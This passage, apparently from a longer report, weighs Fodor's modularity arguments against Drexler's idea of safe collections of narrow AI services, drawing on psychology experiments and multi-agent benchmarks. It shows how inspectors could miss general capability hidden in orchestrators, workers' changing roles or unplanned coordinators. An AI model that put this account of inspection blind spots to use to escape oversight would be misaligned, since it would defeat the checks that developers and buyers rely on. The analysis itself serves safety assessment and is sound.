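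Shanahan and Baars test their design on analogies, which Fodor regarded as the clearest case of thought that draws on unrelated subjects. The news of the strike might remind the shop's owner of a winter when snow closed the motorway, and of how she coped. That memory is hard to find among all the others. In the worst case, the work done by one computer model, ARCS, grows with the square of the number of memories. Another model, MAC/FAC, first makes a crude comparison of the present situation with every memory, then examines the best candidates carefully. Since the crude comparisons are independent, a computer with enough processors can make them all at once, and the search takes about as long with a million memories as with a thousand.

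This is good evidence that distant connections can be found in a feasible amount of time. The search still needs a lot of hardware, since a million memories require a million comparisons. A crude comparison may also miss the snow because snow doesn't look much like a strike.

The workspace idea in psychology descends from an older one in engineering, the "blackboard", which the AI pioneer Allen Newell described in 1962. In a blackboard system, specialised programs read from and write to a shared record. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, says that such programs could solve problems that "no single constituent could solve alone". Engineers built many blackboard systems in the 1980s, and none became a general reasoner, so a shared medium is not enough by itself. A collection also needs a very large stock of specialists or a way of making new ones, and Drexler's model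 would provide both.

### Are the parts still modules?

Fodor could object that these designs work only because their parts are no longer modules. Carruthers replies in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006) by distinguishing two senses in which a module can't use most of the mind's information. A system with *narrow-scope encapsulation* can never use a particular body of information that makes up most of what the mind contains. A system with *wide-scope encapsulation* can't use most of the mind's information on any one occasion, though it may use a different part each time.

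For example, a shop might have 10,000 records. A pricing service with narrow-scope encapsulation might only ever have access to the same 20. With wide-scope encapsulation, it could open any 20 for each job, so it might open all 10,000 over 500 jobs. Fodor's argument works only against the narrow-scope service, which can never get information about the shipping route if that isn't in its 20 records. The wide-scope service might open the right record, provided that something helps it choose.

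In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, Carruthers describes how little a part with access to everything might do. He imagines a simple module for deciding how to act. It takes the animal's strongest desire and searches for a belief that some action would satisfy it. If the animal can perform the action now, it does so. If not, the module looks for something that would make the action possible. If it finds nothing after a fixed number of steps, it moves on to the next desire. Any belief might be useful to this module, but it can do little except chain conditional beliefs together. Carruthers accepts that human decisions involve far more.

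Critics think the looser definitions of modularity give up too much. *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink* (Wilson, 2008) questions the conception that Carruthers's book relies on. *Back to the Fodor-modules* (Beaulac, 2014) defends Fodor's notion and calls the weaker ones, including those of Carruthers and of Barrett and Kurzban, uninformative.

The objection is especially serious for AI services. A general language model that can take in only a fiftieth of the shop's records at a time has wide-scope encapsulation with respect to them. Carruthers could reply that he needed encapsulation only to keep the amount of computation manageable, and that wide-scope encapsulation does this. That is a fair defence of his psychology, but a supplier's promise that every part of its product was a module in this sense would give buyers very little assurance about safety.

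Even the need for encapsulation is doubtful. Carruthers thinks the only argument for massive modularity as such is that it keeps computation manageable, since the other evidence shows at most that the mind has *some* modules. Samuels's comparison with a library card weakens this argument, and Shanahan and Baars add that having a lot of information to consult doesn't make a problem intractable. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the work grows extremely fast, for instance by doubling with every item added. The work of looking something up in a well-organised store grows much more slowly. One common method takes about 20 steps to find an item among a million and about 30 among a billion. Shanahan and Baars conclude that nobody has shown unencapsulated reasoning to be unmanageable, although how the brain finds what is relevant still needs explaining.

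Modular designs might still work even if computing limits don't force anyone to build a mind, or an AI system, out of modules. An engineer would then choose between narrow parts and a general model on other grounds, such as cost or ease of inspection.

### Where an inspector should look

If Fodor is right, someone inspecting a general-purpose collection should look for the part that does the general reasoning, whatever it is called. If no part does, they can expect the collection to fail when something unforeseen happens, and can regard it as a set of tools.

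If the massive-modularity theorists are right, narrow services connected by a simple shared medium could together have general capability, even if no part is general. An inspector who found every service narrow might therefore approve a collection that could do almost anything. She would also have to examine what connects the services and test the whole collection on problems that nobody designed it to solve.

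Both sides therefore deny that narrow parts are enough to keep a general-purpose collection safe. They disagree about where the general capability would be, which affects what an inspector should examine:

| Design | What to examine | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor's central system | The part with the widest access to information | It handles unusual messages well |
| Common pool with templates | The templates, and whatever creates new ones | A template that accepts nearly anything |
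| Matching by vectors | The program that turns tasks into vectors | It places unfamiliar tasks correctly |
| Competition for processing time | The rule that allocates computing time | It reliably favours what turns out to matter |
| Language cycle | The component that joins sentences | It needs wide knowledge to join them |
| Global workspace | The scores and the record of broadcasts | Long chains of services solving new problems |

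Most of these warning signs are also signs that the product works well. The shop's owner would be delighted if the system placed unfamiliar tasks correctly, and she might not see that as a reason to call an inspector.

The two sides also imply different ways of making a collection narrow again. On Fodor's view, removing the general component would be enough. A global workspace may have no such component to remove, and Shanahan and Baars count it as an advantage that the system keeps working, only slightly less well, when individual processes fail. They also value being able to add new processes without changing the existing ones. This is a problem for an inspector, because someone could add a strike detector to a collection after she had approved it, and all the services she had examined would be unchanged.

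## What experiments on people show about coordination

People have specialised systems, or modules, for seeing, hearing and speaking, but they can also handle problems that nobody prepared them for. Carruthers thinks language makes this possible by combining the outputs of different modules into sentences, and psychologists can test that idea. If he is right, people should have trouble combining information from different modules when their language system is damaged or occupied with another task.

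### Looking for keys in a small room

The best-known test goes back to an experiment on rats. In 1986 Ken Cheng let rats find food in a corner of a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them and put them back to look for it again. The shape of the box narrows the search to two corners, because diagonally opposite corners have the same arrangement, such as a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. Strong smells and differences in brightness distinguished the two corners, yet the rats searched both equally often. Cheng concluded that rats recover their bearings with an encapsulated module that uses only shape.

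Toddlers did the same in a small white room with one bright blue wall, while adults went to the correct corner. *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, 1999) reports that children began to succeed at about six, when many of them also began using "left" and "right" to describe the room. In a separate test of five- to seven-year-olds, those who could produce phrases like "left of the orange one" did better, while age, vocabulary size and non-verbal intelligence made no difference. The researchers suspected that such phrases let people combine information about direction and colour, because every language has words for both and a grammar that lets speakers combine words on any subject.

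To test this, researchers had sixteen students learn to repeat political newspaper articles aloud, word by word, as a recording played, which kept their language busy. While still talking, each student watched an experimenter hide some keys in a corner of a fabric room about 1.9 by 1.2 metres, turned round at least ten times with eyes closed, and then pointed to where they thought the keys were. After four of these searches, the students did four more without talking. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time, someone who used only the room's shape 50%, and someone who combined shape with colour 100%. The table shows the results of this and later experiments in the series.

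| People | Task while searching | Hiding place | Where they looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Repeating speech | A corner | The correct corner and its opposite, about equally |
| The same 16 | None | A corner | Mostly the correct corner |
| 16 others | Clapping a changing rhythm | A corner | Mostly the correct corner |
| 12 | Repeating speech | Directly behind a blue or white wall | The correct wall, in 11 cases |
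| 16 | Repeating speech | To the left or right of a wall that the experimenters then moved | Mostly the correct side, but of either wall |
| 12 | None | The same | Mostly the correct place |

Clapping made people somewhat less accurate, but talking had a much larger effect. Clapping was at least as demanding, since people who clapped did no better on a separate test of visual attention than people who talked. People who talked could still find an object directly behind a coloured wall, so they hadn't overlooked the colour. They failed only when they had to combine a direction with a colour. The experiment with movable walls gave the same result even though people in it didn't have to recover their bearings, so the difficulty wasn't limited to people who were lost.

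Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues also considered whether talking makes every task a little harder. Talking reduced the use of shape by about 2 percentage points and the use of colour by at most 8. If those were its only effects, people who needed both should have done about 10 points worse, but they did much worse than that. The calculation is rough, since the 8 points come from one mistake among 12 people, but it supports the claim that talking interfered with combining shape and colour.

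### Fish, toddlers and clearer instructions

Other researchers soon found ways to make the effect disappear. The students in the original experiment were told only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, gave 19 students the same vague instructions. They told another 19 that they would have to find a hidden object, and gave them a practice run. Talking made the first group less accurate, although they still used the blue wall more than chance predicts. It made no significant difference to the second group. The practice may have helped the second group devise a method, but the hiding place changed from trial to trial, so they still had to remember a new combination of side and colour while they talked.

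Sixteen more students did a spatial task instead of repeating spoken news. They pictured a block letter, such as F, and mentally went round its corners, saying "yes" if a corner was at the top or bottom and "no" if it wasn't. These students did no better with the blue wall than in a completely white room, and they used the wall less than the students who had repeated the news under the same vague instructions. Repeating the news may therefore have interfered with spatial thinking or attention as well as language.

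In *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), Ratliff and Newcombe reported similar results and also found that neither task stopped people from using the coloured wall in a larger room. They proposed that people weigh shape and colour by how reliable, noticeable and useful each seems, an explanation that doesn't require a sealed module for shape.

*Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation* (Bek, Blades and colleagues, 2009) compared how accurately people searched a room while repeating prose or nonsense syllables. If people use words and grammar to combine information, repeating prose should make their searches less accurate. The 24 people analysed were slightly more accurate with prose, though the difference could have been due to chance. Searches in both conditions were more accurate than guessing, but this is weak evidence that people combined information,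 because using the shape of the room would also beat guessing.

Animals are a more obvious problem for the language theory. Monkeys, pigeons, chicks and fish can all use shape and landmarks together to find their way, though none of them can form a phrase like "left of the blue wall". Defenders of the theory have replied that the animals get a lot of training, but training doesn't explain why children of 17 to 24 months succeeded when researchers made the room four times as large.

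Carruthers, in *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought*, offers another explanation for the fish. A fish might follow a fixed rule of looking first for the landmark and then for the corner with the right shape, using both facts without ever combining them in one thought. Critics complained that nobody could test this, and he answered that two theories can differ before anyone knows how to test the difference. That is true, but if two steps in a fixed order are enough for a fish, they could be enough for an adult, so the room is a poor test of his own theory. The kitchenware shop's rule for port strikes would also pass a test like this without any general ability to connect facts.

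Carruthers has a better answer to the suggestion that words merely help people remember. Children in the small room already use its shape but neglect its colour. If words worked as reminders, knowing colour words should have predicted success, but knowing "left" and "right" predicted it instead. His claim is also narrower than some critics suppose. He accepts that the brain combines sight with hearing, for example, without language, and claims that language is needed only where the outputs of different belief-forming modules are combined for further reasoning.

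### Reasoning after losing language

Repeating a newspaper article occupies language only partly and for a few minutes. Severe *aphasia*, a loss of language caused by brain damage, is a more drastic test. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues from a *double dissociation*, in which brain damage can impair either language or thought while sparing the other. If thinking took place in language, losing language should always impair thinking.

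One man with severe aphasia could no longer handle grammar and had no words for mental states. Brain scans showed he had lost the use of almost his entire left hemisphere. The psychologist Rosemary Varley used mime to explain tasks that tested whether he could work out what someone with a mistaken belief would think or do, and he solved them easily. Carruthers cites this case himself, since he believes a separate module handles reasoning about other people's minds.

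Varley and Michael Siegal also tried a version of the room experiment on people with aphasia. They spun a scale model of the room in front of each patient, and every patient found the object using both shape and landmark. This seems to contradict the suggestion by Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues that people with impaired language might search as young children do. Carruthers objects that only the model turned, so the patients never lost their own bearings. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why language should matter when a person is disoriented and not when a model turns.

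Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion as the evidence from patients. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes a network on the left side of the brain that responds to spoken, written and signed sentences but not to mental arithmetic or computer programming. The network also becomes active when people look at pictures of events, but as the title indicates, people can understand the pictures without it. Activity in a scan therefore doesn't prove that a task depends on the active region.

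More recent evidence on the other side comes from Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* that linguistic factors are critically involved in conscious thinking. They scanned native users of Japanese Sign Language solving illustrated puzzles and watching stories in sign. Brain activity shared by the two tasks would fit that view, but it could also arise if people silently describe a puzzle to themselves while another part of the brain solves it.

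People with aphasia often have trouble with memory, attention or spatial skills too, as *The curious case of the Cat Rescue* notes, so when a patient fails a reasoning test, the lost language may not be the cause. A success is more informative, because it shows that an adult can do the task with very little language. But these adults learned language as children, and it may have helped build abilities that survived without it.

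### The multiple-demand network

If language doesn't do most of the coordinating, the *multiple-demand network* might. This set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and top of the brain, becomes active in many kinds of difficult task, including holding information in memory, resisting a habitual response and switching attention. Some language regions are also in the frontal lobes, so damage there can affect either system, and researchers have to separate the two carefully.

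Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, did so in three steps:

1. They used a large collection of brain scans to map how likely each part of the brain was to belong to the multiple-demand network or the language system.
2. For each of 80 patients with brain damage, they calculated how much of the damage fell within each system, giving more weight to the places most likely to belong to it.
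3. They compared both amounts with the patient's loss of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is of little use.

Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the language system did not. The reverse was true for verbal fluency, which depends on producing words. This second result shows that the method could detect the effects of damage to the language system, which rules out the objection that the language map was too inaccurate to predict anything.

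*Integrated brain connectivity analysis with fMRI, DTI, and sMRI* used machine learning to predict intelligence from scans of healthy people, and also found that language networks were related to general intelligence, but not closely. This is weaker evidence than the patient studies provide, because a brain region can help predict intelligence without contributing to it.

Together, these findings suggest that many kinds of thinking share a resource. That fits Fodor's picture better than one in which each module works alone, though it is also compatible with modules competing for a scarce resource. Researchers still disagree about whether fluid intelligence is one ability or several. If it is several, the "network" might contain specialised parts that difficult problems usually need at the same time.

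### Reasoning or allocating

The lesion results also don't show what the shared resource does. It might work out answers, or it might only decide which specialised parts should work on which piece of a problem. An architects' office might have a scheduler who assigns people to projects but has never designed anything. If she fell ill, routine projects would carry on from habit, but unusual ones would suffer, and an observer might conclude that she had been the office's best architect. Similarly, damage to a part of the brain that only assigns work could look like damage to a part that reasons.

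In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, people followed sets of new rules, only one of which applied at a time. As the number of rules grew, people with lower fluid intelligence made more mistakes, and their multiple-demand brain regions responded less to the events that mattered for the rule. In earlier work, even rules that people knew to be irrelevant could cause errors. People seem to have difficulty selecting the relevant part of a task, which sounds more like allocation than reasoning.

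But directing attention may be hard to separate from reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. The experimenters had divided the task into rules and told people when each applied. Nobody had told the shop's owner to concentrate on the email's aside about dockers. To know that it deserved her attention, she had to see what it meant for her pans, and by then she had done much of the reasoning. The global workspace and Sperber's competition between modules are attempts to show that simpler processes could direct attention well enough. The lesion studies can't show whether people rely on one of those designs or on a central reasoner.

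### Why services need not work like brains

Even a complete account of human coordination would not settle how AI services have to coordinate. In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers points out that evolution has to build new mechanisms from what already exists, often by linking or reusing systems that served other purposes, so the result may be clumsy. He thinks language came to join modules in this way, as a by-product of a system that evolved for communication. Engineers, by contrast, can let two services share information by giving them a common file.

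Brains are also limited by the energy that nerve tissue uses and the space that long connections take up, so each link between modules has to be useful enough to justify both. Carruthers suggests that our ancestors' modules didn't exchange more information because there was no clear need. Software connections use resources too, but a company can add a thousand in an afternoon and remove them the next day. It can also run a thousand copies of a useful service, whereas a person has one multiple-demand network for everything she is trying to do. Some of what looks like central coordination in people may be a way of rationing limited capacity that AI developers can buy more of.

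A brain also has to control a single body. A person can't walk to the warehouse and the bank at once, so she eventually has to choose one action from her competing plans. A collection of services can order pans, answer a customer and change a price at the same time, so it doesn't have to settle on a single plan. It may need a shared decision only where actions conflict, for instance when two services are about to spend the same money.

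These differences limit what the human case can show about software. If people reasoned generally without a shared resource, that would prove such a design is possible, regardless of why it evolved. The lesion studies make people a poor example of that design, but they don't show that it is impossible in software. Fodor's argument doesn't have this limitation, because it is about access to information, which matters as much in software as in brains.

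## Testing whether the work can be divided, and what divides it

Engineers' freedom to connect AI services only helps if the work can be divided into tasks that narrow services can do. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that this creates a dilemma for Drexler, because powerful services are hard to make safe one at a time, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that could compete with a single general agent. The kitchenware shop's six services are weak enough to trust, but they missed the strike. The owner could replace them with one service that looks after supplies, which would probably notice the strike, but she would have to trust a general model with her orders and her bank account.

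### Does work come in pieces?

Ngo's example of a task that doesn't divide is the essay he was writing. His overall impression of Drexler's ideas came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of other knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how to give the understanding to one service and the writing to another, because the two would have had to exchange nearly everything.

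Drexler starts with companies, which do things no single employee could. A chemist and an accountant can train at the same time in different places because neither needs much of what the other is learning. He thinks merging their daily work in one system would bring little benefit.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described this kind of structure in 1962 as *nearly decomposable*. The components inside each part interact strongly with one another and only weakly with those in other parts. Each part behaves almost independently over a short period, while over a longer period the parts affect each other mainly through a few totals. The shop's bookkeeping, for example, depends on how much the warehouse spends in a month and hardly at all on which shelf holds the pans.

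Weak connections between tasks can still matter a great deal. Customers' emails almost never affect the price of a pan, so a division of work that ignores this connection will do well nearly every week but fail during a strike, when the emails do affect the price.

Drexler cites a mixture-of-experts translation network whose sub-networks came to specialise during training, although translating a sentence looks like a single task. This is good evidence that work can have parts nobody has noticed. But he describes the specialities as peculiar, and no engineer chose them. Ngo accepts that general AI may well consist of modules, but argues that modules with roles people have specified, or can even understand, will lose to modules that a system has learned for itself. He adds that if a service doesn't have to perform a known task, one could call each lobe of the brain a service, and the term would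 no longer imply any safety. Drexler's argument therefore requires divisions that people can write down, and whether those exist has to be checked for each task.

### Counting what the parts need from each other

A buyer or an inspector can test a task on paper before anybody builds anything:

1. List the subtasks.
2. For each subtask, ask what it must know about each of the others. With *n* subtasks there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links.
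3. For each link that the work requires, estimate how often something important will go missing when one service passes its result to another.

Suppose the shop's owner wants to compare three possible suppliers. She could have three services investigate one supplier each and a fourth compare their reports. Four subtasks have 12 possible links, but this job needs only three, from each investigation to the comparison. Negotiating a new contract with the foundry also has four subtasks: agreeing the price, the quantity, the delivery dates and the payment terms. But a lower price may require a bigger order, which may need a later delivery and more time to pay, so all 12 links matter. It would be sensible to leave the whole contract to one negotiator.

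The count can include only links that somebody foresees. Before the email from Lyon, nobody would have listed a link from complaints to the price of pans. The owner could partly correct for this by checking whether the links on her list would have carried news of last year's worst surprises to the services that needed it.

Small failure rates at each handover compound quickly. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time and a single failure spoils the job, a job with 10 handovers succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with 20 succeeds about 36% of the time.

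Checking handovers changes this a lot. Let *p* be the chance that a handover succeeds and *d* the chance that a check detects a failure. If the software repeats a handover once when it detects a failure, the chance of success becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*. If *p* is 95%, a check that detects 80% of failures raises the chance of success to 98.8%.

| Checking | 10 handovers | 20 handovers |
|---|---|---|
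| None | 60% | 36% |
| Catches 20% of failures | 66% | 44% |
| Catches 80% of failures | 89% | 79% |

These figures assume that failures are independent, that the checks never reject good work and that no later step repairs a mistake. They are only rough, but they show how much depends on the checker's quality. A checker that shares the worker's model, and so its blind spots, might be nearer to 20%.

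How hard it is to check a service's work also depends on the kind of mistake. A narrow service can check that an invoice adds up, but checking that a summary has left out nothing important is much harder. If the translation service reduced the email from Lyon to a complaint about a late parcel, a checker could catch the omission only if it read the original and recognized why the dockers mattered. Good checking can therefore require the general reasoner that the owner was trying to do without.

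### One agent against a team

Researchers have tested these ideas by giving the same tasks to one agent and to several. In this research an "agent" is usually a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, so the single agent and the team members are all general models. The experiments therefore show whether dividing the work helps, but not whether narrow services could do each part of it.

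*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The arrangements were a single agent and four kinds of team. All had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so a team couldn't win just by using more computation. In an *independent* team, agents work alone and the software joins their answers. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks it. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate with each other. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets its workers exchange messages.

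| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
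| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On average the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied by task. Financial analysis resembles the comparison of suppliers in that the work can be divided. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these things in turn and ran out of room to do them thoroughly.

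In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Messages between the agents used up computing that they needed for planning.

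Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. The office tasks don't fit this rule very well, because the debating team did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. If the rule holds in general, teams should help with fewer tasks as models improve, because a better model leaves a team less room to improve on it.

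The paper's "error amplification" figures, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at 53.4%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often. Error amplification had no significant effect on performance once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

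A breakdown by type of error is more helpful. One type was omission, in which an agent failed to use a fact it had already established. The omission rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 24.1% for independent teams, but only 8.3% for centralised teams. An orchestrator that reads every agent's work can supply a fact that one of them has left out. Centralised teams took more turns, however, averaging 27.7 compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

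### Is it the teamwork or the extra computing?

Teams of agents often use more computing than single agents, so a team may do better because of the extra computing rather than because it divides the work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared the two on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. When both were allowed the same amount of thinking, single agents did as well as teams or better.

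The paper explains this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *A* be the correct answer, *X* the information one agent has, and *Y* the message it writes about *X* for a second agent. Write *I*(*A*; *X*) for how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *A*. Then

*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*).

A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any that its writer didn't have. If a summary mentions only the late parcel, the pricing service can't recover the information about dockers, however capable it is. A single agent keeps all of *X*, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it well. In a very long file, it may overlook what a short message would have made obvious. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, or when the team can use more computing.

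Extra computing doesn't always help a team. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used a search process to improve a single agent and a team that included a planner and an executor. Both scored 0.739, even when the team had two to three times as much computing. *PACE* (2026) proposes a way to isolate the value of communication. A model answers each question five times. In one condition, the software takes a vote on the answers. In the other, the same answers start a debate, so any difference in the result must come from the messages.

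The best size for a team depends on what one measures. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built applications, and token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as the teams grew, so smaller teams used fewer tokens to build an application.

### Separating the researcher from the coder

Drexler's model depends on dividing up AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divided some of it between two agents. The "Researcher" designed experiments and interpreted their results, but couldn't write or run experiment code. The "Coder", which was always Claude Opus 4.8, turned each experiment description into a program, ran it on a single GPU and wrote a report. Two other models, one for each direction, monitored the messages between the agents to make sure both kept to their jobs.

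The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Human experts attempted them with the same Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn scored each Researcher by how little computing its experiments needed to match an expert's result, so one that needed 10 hours of computing instead of the expert's 20 would score 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task.

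They also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone, to check whether dividing the work did any harm. It scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 as the Researcher with a separate Coder. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the uncertainty is wide enough that dividing the work might have lowered the score by about 30% or raised it by about 67%. Dividing the work nearly doubled the cost, from $101 to $190 a run. The lone agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and was slightly more likely to mistake random variation for progress.

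This supports Drexler's view that research has separable parts. The link between designing an experiment and running it is quite narrow, since only a description and a report pass between them. *rTaste* (2026) also uses a separate executor, but it tested dividing the design work among a team of researchers. The team's proposals were, on average, not measurably better than those of a single researcher using the same model. Designing an experiment may therefore be harder to divide, more like writing Ngo's essay than running a chemical company.

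The tasks in *TasteVal* also came with a clear score, which makes it easy to tell another agent what to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The two agents also had broader abilities than narrow services would. The software limited the Researcher's connections by blocking it from running experiments itself, but the model could still write code.

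### Inside the coordinators

Ngo thought that combining modules for new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. A service that did this for arbitrary tasks would probably also need long episodes, because it would have to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guessed Drexler would reply that this overseer could also be built from bounded services, which would return them to arguing about how well its job can be divided. Published designs now show what developers use as the overseer.

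In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans an investigation and subagents search in parallel. Moonshot built an "agent swarm" into its Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026. The Japanese company Sakana AI developed a small coordinator called the Conductor, which Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*.

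| Coordinator | What it knows | What it decides | How developers prepared it | The workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lead agent | The user's question and the subagents' findings | How to split the search and when to stop | Written instructions for a general model | General Claude models |
| Kimi K2.5's orchestrator | The whole task and the subagents' results | How many subagents to create and what each does | Training by trial and reward | General subagents, with roles it invents |
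| Conductor | The question and a list of workers | The subtasks, who does each, and which earlier answers they see | Training by trial and reward on 960 problems | Larger general models from several companies |

None of the three uses specialised models as workers. Kimi K2.5 might create a "Physics Researcher" and a "Fact Checker", but the orchestrator invents these roles for the task at hand. Anthropic's system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

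Moonshot's training method shows how hard it can be to make a general model share its work. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, explains that the subagents stay fixed during training and only the orchestrator learns. In its announcement, Kimi describes a common failure called "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator ignores its subagents and does everything itself. To prevent this, the developers added two temporary rewards to the one for completing the task:

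*reward* = *λ*₁ × *subagents created* + *λ*₂ × *subtasks finished* + *quality of the result*

The first term alone would have encouraged the orchestrator to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second rewards it for finished subtasks. The developers reduced *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, after which the reward depended only on the result.

They also measured the orchestrator's speed in "critical steps", which are its own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the total is 32 critical steps. Splitting the 30-step subtask in half reduces the total to 17, but splitting the 10-step subtask doesn't change it.

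Moonshot attributes serial collapse, the orchestrator's tendency to keep work together until it learned to divide it, to delayed and infrequent feedback from the subagents. By this account, division is hard to learn even where it would be useful, so serial collapse doesn't necessarily support Ngo. The main benefit Moonshot reports is speed. A swarm of up to 100 subagents could finish some broad searches up to 4.5 times faster than one agent. That is a good commercial reason to divide work, but not a reason to make the subagents narrow.

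Outsiders know little about how companies train other commercial coordinators. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) finds that, among the industrial systems it reviews, only Moonshot has publicly disclosed training a coordinator with reinforcement learning. Moonshot hasn't published enough for anyone to reproduce that training.

The Conductor is better evidence for Drexler. It has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than its best workers, and it writes its whole plan as three lists. For one programming problem, it assigned the algorithm to one model and the program to another, and gave the second model the first one's answer. It averaged 77.27 across seven tests, compared with 74.78 for GPT-5, its best worker. It also beat workers that had five attempts to revise their own answers, so the gain didn't come only from calling models more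 often.

So coordinating the work may take much less ability than doing it. But the Conductor began as a general language model, and the test questions either contained what the workers needed to know or asked for knowledge they already had. The tests therefore didn't require finding an important fact hidden in, say, the purchasing records.

### Few permissions and wide influence

Some newer designs forbid the orchestrator to do the work itself. In *AOrchestra* (2026), it can only delegate a subtask or end the task. When it delegates, it chooses the subagent's instructions, background information, tools and model.

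The orchestrator can bring about anything its subagents can do, so an inspector has to count their permissions as well as its own two, which alone would make it look very narrow. The orchestrator also chooses the background information, and so decides what is relevant to each subtask. Fodor thought no encapsulated system could do this in general.

The workers' names can be just as misleading. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), the same worker may be a browsing agent at one moment and a reviewer at the next, because the surrounding software changes its instructions, tools and access to a shared message board. An inspector who approved the "reviewer" would have approved only one temporary configuration of a general worker. Ordinary software still keeps some control, because it withholds the tool for sending the final report until the orchestrator has passed certain checks, which the orchestrator can't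 choose to skip.

### Swapping the coordinator

Researchers can test how much a collection depends on its coordinator by changing only the coordinator. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *SwarmBench*, where ten models took turns directing the same pool of workers on eight kinds of task, from downloading files to finding the cause of a system failure. The coordinator couldn't use tools or answer the question itself, and the researchers hid part of the task from it so that its own knowledge would matter less.

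Average scores still ranged from 25.15 to 50.49. The best worker scored 24.41 alone, so the weakest coordinator added almost nothing, while the strongest, GPT-5.4, doubled the result. Coordinators were generally better at handing out subtasks than at combining the answers. The spread in scores is strong evidence for Ngo's claim that coordination takes broad ability, at least when the tasks vary this much. Some of the spread may come from strong coordinators putting their own reasoning into the instructions, since a model that isn't allowed to solve a mathematical problem can still break it into easy steps.

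Kim and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. On their web-research test, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, probably because a capable worker can make sense of a poor instruction. Narrower workers are less able to do this, so their coordinator has to get more right. The shop's services can't do it. If the coordinator leaves the strike out of its instructions to the pricing service, the service will calculate a price from the old delivery date.

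The shop's owner could run the same kind of test. She could give 500 of last year's messages, including those that surprised her, to both a fixed set of rules and a general model, with the same six services behind each. If the rules did just as well, coordinating her shop would be a bounded job, and the whole collection could stay narrow. If the rules handled 480 messages correctly and the general model 495, she would need to read the 15 that made the difference, because one late delivery of pans could cost her more than all the routine messages put together.

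## Judging whether a coordinator would appear unplanned

Suppose the kitchenware shop's owner runs that test, finds that fixed rules are good enough and leaves her six services as they are. Her collection could still acquire a general coordinator without her deciding that it should. Someone might add one to save money, training might produce one inside a component she bought for another purpose, or the services might start to coordinate by interacting with each other. In each case the coordinator is unplanned in that nobody decided the whole collection should have one, even if people chose each step.

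| Route | How it could happen in the shop | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
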